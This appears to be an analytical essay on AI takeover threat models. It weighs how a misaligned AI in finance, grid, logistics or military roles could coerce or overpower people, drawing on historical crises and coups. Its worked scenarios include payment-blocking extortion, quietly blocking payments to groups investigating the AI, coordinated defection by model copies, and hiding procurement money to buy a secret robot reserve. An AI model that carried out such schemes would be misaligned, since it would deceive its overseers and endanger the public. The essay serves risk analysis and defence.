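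An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and within about twenty minutes most shares were back near their earlier prices. Before then, some had sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades. Share trades took three days to settle at the time, so nobody had to recover any money, as with the cancelled nickel trades.

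Authorities did not arrest Navinder Sarao until 2015. He was a London trader who had placed misleading orders that day, and experts still disagree about how much he contributed. The five-second halt worked without anyone knowing who or what was responsible, so it would have worked just as well against a misaligned AI that could not disable the halt.

Even a lasting stock market crash does not necessarily stop factories. The Dow fell by more than 22% on 19 October 1987, and the American economy grew by about 4% the following year. Millions of people lost their jobs in the 2008 crisis, but this happened over many months, and mainly because banks were close to failing and had stopped lending.

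### Russia's frozen reserves

The largest attempt to use financial exclusion against an armed state began on 26 February 2022, two days after Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States, the European Union and their allies announced that they would stop Russia's central bank from using its reserves in their countries. Russia lost access to about $300 billion of its $640 billion. Most of this money consisted of claims on Western institutions, above all Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks. These institutions stopped following the Russian central bank's instructions, so no physical seizure was needed.

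After Western countries imposed sanctions in February 2022, the rouble lost about a third of its value in two weeks. Russia raised interest rates to 20%, limited withdrawals of foreign currency and made exporters convert most of their earnings into roubles. By the end of April the currency was above its pre-war level. The IMF had forecast that the economy would shrink by 8.5% that year, but official figures put the fall at between 1% and 2%. Those figures somewhat understate the economic damage, because building tanks counts as output. Russia issues roubles itself, so it could keep paying its soldiers, and it was still fighting at the end of 2025.

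The countries blocking Russia's money also needed its oil and gas, and exempted many energy payments. High prices helped Russia earn over $200 billion more abroad in 2022 than it spent there, which replaced most of the money it could no longer use. After sanctions in 2014, Russia had also built its own system for processing card payments, so when Visa and Mastercard pulled out in March 2022, Russians could still use their existing cards at home.

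The freeze hurt Russia. It also helped Ukraine, because Western governments used income from the frozen assets to back $50 billion of loans to Kyiv. But it did not make Russia withdraw. An AI that tried to coerce a large state by blocking its payments would have far fewer allies than those governments had.

### How often sanctions work

In the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott examined 115 cases of sanctions since 1914. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target did what the sanctioning side wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a result of 9 or more as a success. By this measure, 40 cases succeeded, or about a third.

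The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined those 40 in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), and accepted only five:

| Pape's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force, not sanctions, decided the outcome | 18 |
| The target never conceded | 8 |
| The case was really a trade dispute | 6 |
| The evidence was unclear | 3 |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

That cuts the success rate to 5 of 115, or about 4%. Pape argues that nationalism makes people willing to endure hardship, and that governments can shift it onto groups they care less about. Elliott replied in 1998 that Pape had asked whether sanctions could replace force, while she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions helped, often alongside other measures. Pape's question is more relevant to an AI that has no army and would need the blocked payments to work by themselves.

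Both counts may understate how often threats work. Daniel Drezner pointed out in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that a target that expects to give in has reason to do so before the sanctions begin, so sanctions fall disproportionately on stubborn targets.

The success of sanctions also depends on what the sender asks for. The 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* reports that sanctions succeeded in 51% of attempts to get a modest change of policy, but in only 21% of attempts to stop a military adventure. It also finds that financial sanctions work better than restrictions on trade alone. A misaligned AI that asked for something small might therefore get it, but a small concession would not give it much power.

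### Could an AI make a credible demand?

The Irish bank staff stopped payments to press their own demands, and in 1966 this worked. Horgan and colleagues report that the staff returned to work after three months with an immediate pay rise of at least 7.5%. The demand was affordable, the banks could not easily replace thousands of trained staff, and everyone expected the staff to resume their jobs once the dispute ended.

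An AI that blocked payments would find the last condition the hardest to meet. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat also needs a promise, since people have no reason to obey if they expect the punishment anyway. Roughly, they should give in only if

D < q × L × T,

where D is the cost of meeting the demand, q the chance that doing so ends the block, L the loss per day, and T the number of days until they can pay each other in some other way. Suppose an AI blocks payments at several large banks, which costs the country £100 million a day, and the banks need 20 days to get around it. If people think there is an even chance that the AI will keep its word, they should pay no more than

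0.5 × £100 million × 20 = £1 billion.

If the banks have rehearsed a fallback that works in two days, the limit drops to £100 million. Either way, people would be foolish to hand over an army or a protected data centre, because the AI could later use either to do them much more harm. They might refuse even a small demand if they expected another the following week.

The AI would also have reason to distrust its operators. Once it had made a demand, they would want to remove it whether or not they gave in, so if it let payments resume, it would lose whatever protection it had. To keep up the pressure after losing access, it would have to do lasting damage, such as corrupting a bank's records, or control the systems people would use to remove it. Banks keep backups in case their records are corrupted, although restoring them could take days or weeks.

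Victims do pay ransomware gangs, which seems to contradict this. UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress in 2024 that the company had paid a ransom of $22 million, about 0.2% of what it later lent. But the gangs usually ask for an amount the victim can afford, and they hold something the victim cannot recreate, such as a key to locked files or stolen medical records. They also want future victims to believe that paying works. UnitedHealth got little for its money. Services took weeks to return, and a second group later demanded payment over the same stolen data.

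An AI's threat would be considerably stronger with correlated defection, in which the AI systems at most banks, card companies and settlement systems stopped payments together. Few electronic ways to pay would remain, and the disruption might last weeks or months. Losses would also grow each day as firms used up their cash. Governments could respond by printing notes, guaranteeing IOUs and ordering suppliers to deliver, and in 1970 the Irish government paid its workers and pensioners in cash. These measures would be slow and unpleasant, but farms, power stations and lorries would still work, whereas they might not after power cuts or an attack on supply chains.

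An AI might gain more by quietly blocking particular payments and making no demands. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing secret American diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks said that it lost 95% of its revenue, and in October 2011 it temporarily suspended publishing to raise money. It survived, but a few companies had seriously hampered a small organisation without using force. A misaligned AI that screened payments for fraud could do something similar to a group that was investigating it, and each refusal would look like an ordinary mistake. The group would probably find another bank within a few weeks, but if it needed to rent chips to test a new model before release, that delay might be long enough to prevent the test.

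## Finance compared with grid, military and logistics roles

An AI that screens payments might hold up an organisation for a few weeks, while one that controlled its electricity could stop its computers in seconds, though the power would probably be back within a day. Companies and governments are also bringing AI into power grids, transport and armed forces. Some of these roles would give a misaligned AI more leverage than others, where leverage means how much lasting physical effect the AI could have compared with what people can undo or replace.

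The table compares the roles on five tests. A fallback is the manual or other method people use when a system fails. Military AI has two rows because its position would change so much if machines replaced soldiers.

| Role | Speed of physical effect | Fallback | What people can undo | Need for human cooperation | Ability to resist removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Usually days or weeks | Good: cash, IOUs, loans, other networks | Many payments, but not what the money has already built | High | Low |
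| Grid | Seconds | Fair: generators, then crews working by hand | Most blackouts within a day, but not deaths or wrecked equipment | Low to cause a blackout, high to run the grid | Low |
| Logistics | Hours | Good at some firms, poor at others | Nearly everything, over days or months | Low to stop deliveries, high to make them | Low |
| Military, as in 2026 | Minutes, once people have authorised an attack | Good: officers and soldiers can fight without it | Not deaths or destruction | High | Low |
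| Military, if machines replaced soldiers | Minutes | Poor: only forces the AI does not control | Not deaths or destruction | Low at first, higher as machines need repairs | High |

Finance gives an AI little leverage on most of these tests, because people can usually tolerate delayed payments and remove the AI from its role, although anything it has already financed remains.

### Two blackouts

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the systems of Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Most had power again in less than six hours (Kessler 2016, *Lessons Learned from the Power Outage in Ukraine*). Outages are common there in winter, so customers had no reason to think this one was unusual.

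The attackers who targeted Ukraine's power grid in 2015 worked entirely remotely and needed no help from anyone at the substations. But staff had to restore power by hand on site because the attackers had corrupted software inside the equipment, according to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, a case study from a NATO-accredited research centre. The grid ran under restrictions for some time afterwards.

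An AI that ran a grid could presumably cause an outage at least as easily. It could not stop a worker from closing a switch by hand, and its instructions would have no effect once staff had put the grid under manual control. This fallback depends on having enough people who know how to run the grid by hand, so an electricity company that let AI replace most of its field staff would take longer to recover.

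The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was an accident. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes it to many interacting faults, including gaps in voltage control. Both countries lost their entire mainland electricity supply in a cascade that took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation. *No power, no phone, …. no panic, Cash is king!* (Jimenez, 2025) reports that the blackout affected about 55 million people.

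Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start up. Portugal had two that could start alone, but their first attempts failed. The first of them succeeded more than three and a half hours after the blackout (ENTSO-E, 2025). Lines from Spain later sped up Portugal's recovery, and Spain drew power from France and Morocco. Portugal's transmission grid took about 12 hours to restore and Spain's about 16. By seven the next morning, Spain's grid operator had restored 99.95% of demand (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

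CaixaBank estimated that the blackout cost Spain nearly €400 million, or less than 0.1% of its annual output, according to The Brussels Times' *Blackout cost Spain €400 million* (2025). Spain's main employers' group put the cost at about €1.6 billion. Several people died, including three members of a family in Galicia who breathed generator fumes.

Retail payments also fell sharply during the blackout, mainly because businesses without backup systems could not trade, according to *The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025). The core payment systems kept working. An electricity failure can therefore stop shops from selling even when banks are working, whereas the European Central Bank's ten-hour settlement failure two months earlier did not cut off anyone's electricity.

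A blackout could last far longer if the AI wrecked large transformers, since replacements can take more than a year to arrive. This is the main reason to think that a grid role would let an AI do more damage than a finance role would. But data centres typically keep enough diesel for only a day or two, so a long national blackout might shut down the AI as well. If the AI kept the power on at the sites where it ran, that would show the authorities where to look for it.

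### A shipping line and a carmaker

In June 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya spread through companies around the world, including Maersk, the largest container shipping company. The attack stopped or slowed work at 17 port terminals, among them terminals in Rotterdam and Los Angeles, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk*.

Maersk's chairman later said the company had worked without IT for ten days while it reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs (iTnews, *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*). Staff still handled about 80% of the usual volume by hand, according to SecurityWeek. Maersk estimated the cost at $250 million to $300 million (*World's biggest shipping company counts cost of cyberattack*, 2017). Its revenue nevertheless grew by 13% in 2017, helped by higher freight rates (Maersk, *Annual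 Report 2017*, 2018).

Maersk was also lucky. The attack destroyed nearly every copy of the records its network needed to recognise users and machines, but one survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the machine holding it beforehand.

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), the British carmaker, fared much worse. On 2 September 2025 it announced a cyber incident and said it had shut down all its systems worldwide in response. Production stopped for about five weeks and restarted in stages from 8 October. It returned to normal only in mid-November, according to JLR (2026).

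JLR (2025) reports direct cyber costs of £196 million in the quarter to September. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent non-profit, put the attack's total cost at £1.9 billion and the number of affected businesses at 5,000, according to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025). ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack* gives the centre's cost range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion.

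The two companies probably differ largely because of the work they do. A crane can move a container if a clerk has written its destination on paper. A car factory needs thousands of parts to arrive in the right order, and few people could organise that by telephone.

On these estimates, five weeks without production at one carmaker cost more than a day without electricity in Spain. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that how long a failure lasts can matter more than how many people it affects. An AI in logistics might therefore do more economic damage than one that caused a short blackout, even though the damage would start more slowly.

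JLR stopped its own factories to contain the attack. This is useful evidence about whether people would remove a misaligned AI they depended on. The company accepted enormous losses soon after it found the problem, although it presumably did not expect to lose five weeks of production. It then used financing to reduce the harm, arranging £500 million to pay suppliers early and securing a £1.5 billion loan with a government guarantee.

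### Soldiers who can refuse

An AI in a finance, grid or logistics role can harm people but has little to stop them from switching it off. An army could protect the AI if the army's machines would fight for it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why replacing soldiers with machines matters so much.

Their report is mainly about people who might use AI to seize power, such as a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company. Today, a coup plotter has to persuade some soldiers to join and the rest of the army to stand aside. This rarely works in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be as well. If robots under AI control replaced the soldiers, the plotter would not have to persuade anyone.

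Davidson and colleagues describe four ways this could happen:

- An army deploys machines that obey one leader even when the orders are illegal.
- A developer builds in a secret loyalty, so the machines pass every test but later obey somebody outside the chain of command.
- Somebody with far better hacking abilities than anyone else takes over machines that the army already has.
- A company or official with exclusive access to advanced AI builds a new force in secret.

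A misaligned AI would most resemble the secret loyalty case, except that nobody would have given it the hidden goal on purpose. Davidson and colleagues draw this comparison and add that a person who staged a coup with misaligned AI might succeed only until the AI took power for itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* gives a reason to take this seriously: the leader would have to trust the AI to seize power, and could not easily use humans to control it at the same time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also lists the AI system itself among the actors that might carry out an AI-enabled coup.

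The machines do not need to outnumber the rest of the army. Davidson and colleagues cite cases in which 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon, 60 overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) and ten carried out a coup in Ghana. Such small groups succeed when other troops stay in their barracks. In Gabon, however, French troops put the president back in office within about two days.

These precedents may not apply well to machines. Soldiers often stay out of a coup because they don't want to shoot comrades, or because they expect the plotters to win and run the country much as before. They might be quicker to shoot at robots that nobody admitted to commanding. An AI could reduce this risk by acting through a human leader, but it would then depend on that person's cooperation.

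In one of the report's scenarios, which needs no robots, most officers use the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell them all that the coup already has the army's support. Each officer then stands aside because the others seem to have done so. A misaligned adviser could tell the same lie without being hacked. But a few calls to trusted colleagues might expose it.

### What armies let AI do in 2026

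Military AI in 2026 mostly recommends targets, analyses intelligence, plans supplies and helps steer weapons that people have launched. In Ukraine, some drones guide themselves over the last few hundred metres after a pilot chooses the target, so jamming cannot easily stop them. Some defensive guns on ships can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, because people would react too slowly. As far as outsiders know, no country has an AI-controlled force that could occupy a city without soldiers.

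Human approval can mean very little in practice. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds reviewing a target that an AI system called Lavender had picked. The Israeli army denied relying on the system in this way and said analysts checked targets independently. If the report is right, an AI can have much more influence over who dies than its formal authority suggests, although it still needs somebody to carry out the attack.

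American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic accept all lawful uses of Claude suggests that it wants developers to impose fewer limits on how their models are used. But a contract that permits more uses does not by itself give a model control of weapons.

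Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that several states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, but doubt that every nuclear power would do so. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to help it retaliate if an attack killed its leaders, and a weaker state that was losing ground might find automating launches attractive.

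*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that smaller wars also push armies to give AI more autonomy and more access to sensitive data, because speed and scale become more valuable. It adds, however, that rules requiring human approval could preserve people's power to override the AI. Ukraine's drones fit the argument about autonomy, since jamming made it hard to keep a human in control until the end of a flight.

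These developments make it plausible that AI will gain more military authority, but it does not yet have the kind that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes. Soldiers in 2026 who distrusted a targeting system could turn it off and keep fighting, though with worse information.

### Disrupting a country and ruling it

Causing harm is much easier than governing. The attackers who cut power to Ukrainian homes in 2015 did not gain control of any town, and NotPetya disrupted shipping without giving its makers control of any ships. An AI that blacked out a country would hurt millions of people, but the blackout would not make anyone follow its orders. To rule, it would need people or machines to keep carrying out its orders after its identity became known.

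Chile shows the difference between logistical and military power. In October 1972, truck owners began a strike that held up deliveries across the country for nearly four weeks. President Salvador Allende stayed in office, partly by bringing senior officers into the government. On 11 September 1973, the armed forces moved against him and overthrew him within a day. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses this coup as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. It notes that Allende's coalition had won 44% of the vote in congressional elections six months earlier, but could do little once the military had secretly agreed to defect.

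The truck owners could cause shortages, but Allende could still call on the army. The officers could occupy the presidential palace and arrest people who resisted. A misaligned AI in a grid or logistics role would be in the truck owners' position, but with fewer human supporters.

Finance looks better by this standard than it did in the table. A loan can get people to spend two years building a factory, whereas a blackout makes them stop what they are doing. An AI that controls lending can direct thousands of people without threatening any of them, which an AI that can only switch off their electricity cannot do. This control lasts only while builders trust the payments and nobody objects to the project. An AI that controls logistics has a little of the same power, since it can decide which factory gets scarce parts first.

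### When many systems turn at once

People usually recover from the failure of one system by relying on others. For example, Portugal's grid used lines from Spain, and JLR's suppliers needed banks. Much of this help would be lost if the AIs running the different systems defected together.

The danger depends heavily on whether the systems share a cause of failure. Suppose a takeover needs the AI systems in finance, logistics, the grid and the army to defect together, and each has a 5% chance of being misaligned in a way that would lead it to do so. If these chances are independent, the chance that all four are misaligned is

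0.05⁴ ≈ 0.0006%,

or about six in a million. If all four are copies of one model with the same flaw, the chance is 5%, which is 8,000 times higher. If one developer supplies two of the roles and an unrelated developer supplies the other two, it is 0.05², or 0.25%.

Davidson and colleagues explain how AI systems that look different could share a flaw. An entire AI workforce might be copies or specialised versions of one model. The same AI researchers might also design separate systems and pass on a hidden loyalty to each. They therefore recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. This helps less if the suppliers train their models in similar ways, since the models may then be misaligned for similar reasons.

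Systems with the same flaw would still need a way to know when to act. A copy at a bank and a copy in an army see different information, and a copy that acts too early warns everyone. The officers in Chile agreed on a date beforehand, but AI systems in separate organisations might have no private way to communicate. They could respond to the same public event, such as a war or an announcement that their developer will replace them. Copies of one model might also guess correctly what the others would do, but acting on that guess would be a large risk.

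A common model also gives people more chances to discover the problem. If 1,000 organisations use it, and each has an independent 0.5% chance a year of finding proof that it is misaligned, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

The chances would not really be independent, because a model that can fool one organisation's tests can probably fool similar tests elsewhere. But one clear discovery would be a reason to remove every copy.

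Removing a misaligned model quickly enough would be a serious difficulty. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, which it was not treating as an attacker. Announcing such a timetable for a misaligned model would give every copy a reason to act before the deadline. A government that expected the copies to defect together would want to disconnect those with access to weapons before telling the banks.

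### The machines missing from the list

Financial systems could contribute to a takeover by paying for things that other systems use later, and by hiding the purchases. Suppose an army spends £2 billion a year on military robots that cost £20,000 each. One copy of a misaligned model approves the purchases and keeps the accounts, a second copy manages the warehouses and transport, and a third controls the robots in the field.

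Over five years, the army officially spends £10 billion on 500,000 robots. The purchasing system orders 4% more than that, and the accounts record the extra money as maintenance. The extra spending comes to

4% × £10 billion = £400 million,

which buys another 20,000 robots. The logistics system sends them to depots that do not appear on the army's list.

If the third system kept control of all 500,000 official robots, the additional 20,000 would hardly matter, since they add only 4% to the force. They would matter if the army discovered the misalignment in time, because soldiers could disable every official robot and believe they were safe while 20,000 others were still working. The financial system's main contribution is therefore to hide a reserve.

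The plan works only if several people miss the fraud. The manufacturer knows how many robots it delivered, drivers know where they took them, and depot staff can count the robots they have. Armies also guard ammunition separately, and a robot without any is much less useful. If copies of the model also kept the manufacturer's records, the paperwork would match, and an auditor who checked only the records might never find the fraud. A few soldiers could still uncover it by counting the robots at the depots.

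Repairs might be a more important use for the money. If the official force needs one mechanic for every 50 robots, 10,000 mechanics can weaken it by going home. The AI could instead have spent the £400 million on automated repair sites and spare parts, which would look quite ordinary in an army's accounts, so that it needed fewer mechanics when it turned on people. It would still need fuel or electricity, and factories to replace lost robots, and £400 million would not buy an economy that could supply all of that without humans.

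Like Bank A's lending system, the purchasing system spends its employer's money under the state's protection, but the plan depends on the other two systems. Without a copy that controls the robots, the extra purchases would only leave the army with 20,000 robots it had forgotten about.

### Before and after an AI has an army

An AI with reliable armed force could take many of the things it would otherwise have to buy. It could occupy data centres, seize stocks of chips and protect its own power supply. A freeze on its bank account would matter much less, because it could threaten or ignore the people who imposed it.

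Armed rulers still find money useful. After Germany defeated France in 1940, it made the French government pay 400 million francs a day, supposedly to cover the cost of the occupation. It used the money to buy French goods and pay French workers. Paying people was often easier than guarding them while they worked. An AI with an army might do the same for as long as it needed human labour. But Germany could collect the francs because its army had won, so in this case its financial power came from its military power.

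Money matters more before an AI has armed force, because it helps decide which factories people build and which companies grow. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes a scenario where an AI developer gathers enough wealth and resources to take over other centres of power. In a more detailed version by Davidson and colleagues, a company far ahead in AI raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make weapons. Until late in the scenario, the company looks to the state like a very successful manufacturer, so it never has to hide a private army while it grows.

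Davidson and colleagues also mention, but do not analyse, a company that outgrows the state without using force. A simple calculation shows how long this might take. Suppose the company produces 1% of a country's output and grows by 50% a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. The company will produce half of all output after *n* years, where

(1.50 ÷ 1.03)ⁿ = 99, so *n* ≈ 12.

If the company instead doubled in size every year, it would need about seven years. Either way, its growth would be front-page news for most of that time.

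Davidson and colleagues think governments might still respond too slowly. Competition cases can take years, and a rich company can lobby and go to court. The Pentagon acted against Anthropic within days, but breaking up a company that produced a tenth of the country's output would be far more disruptive. Officials might keep putting it off.

Financial control could also influence which AI system eventually gets military authority. If investment funds and banks used copies of one misaligned model, those copies could favour its developer, which could then afford more chips and produce better models. The army might choose that developer because its product was the best, without anyone having bribed an official or bought a weapon. The army would still decide what to test, what the model could control and how many soldiers to keep, so the financial systems could make their preferred model a stronger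 candidate but could not give it command.
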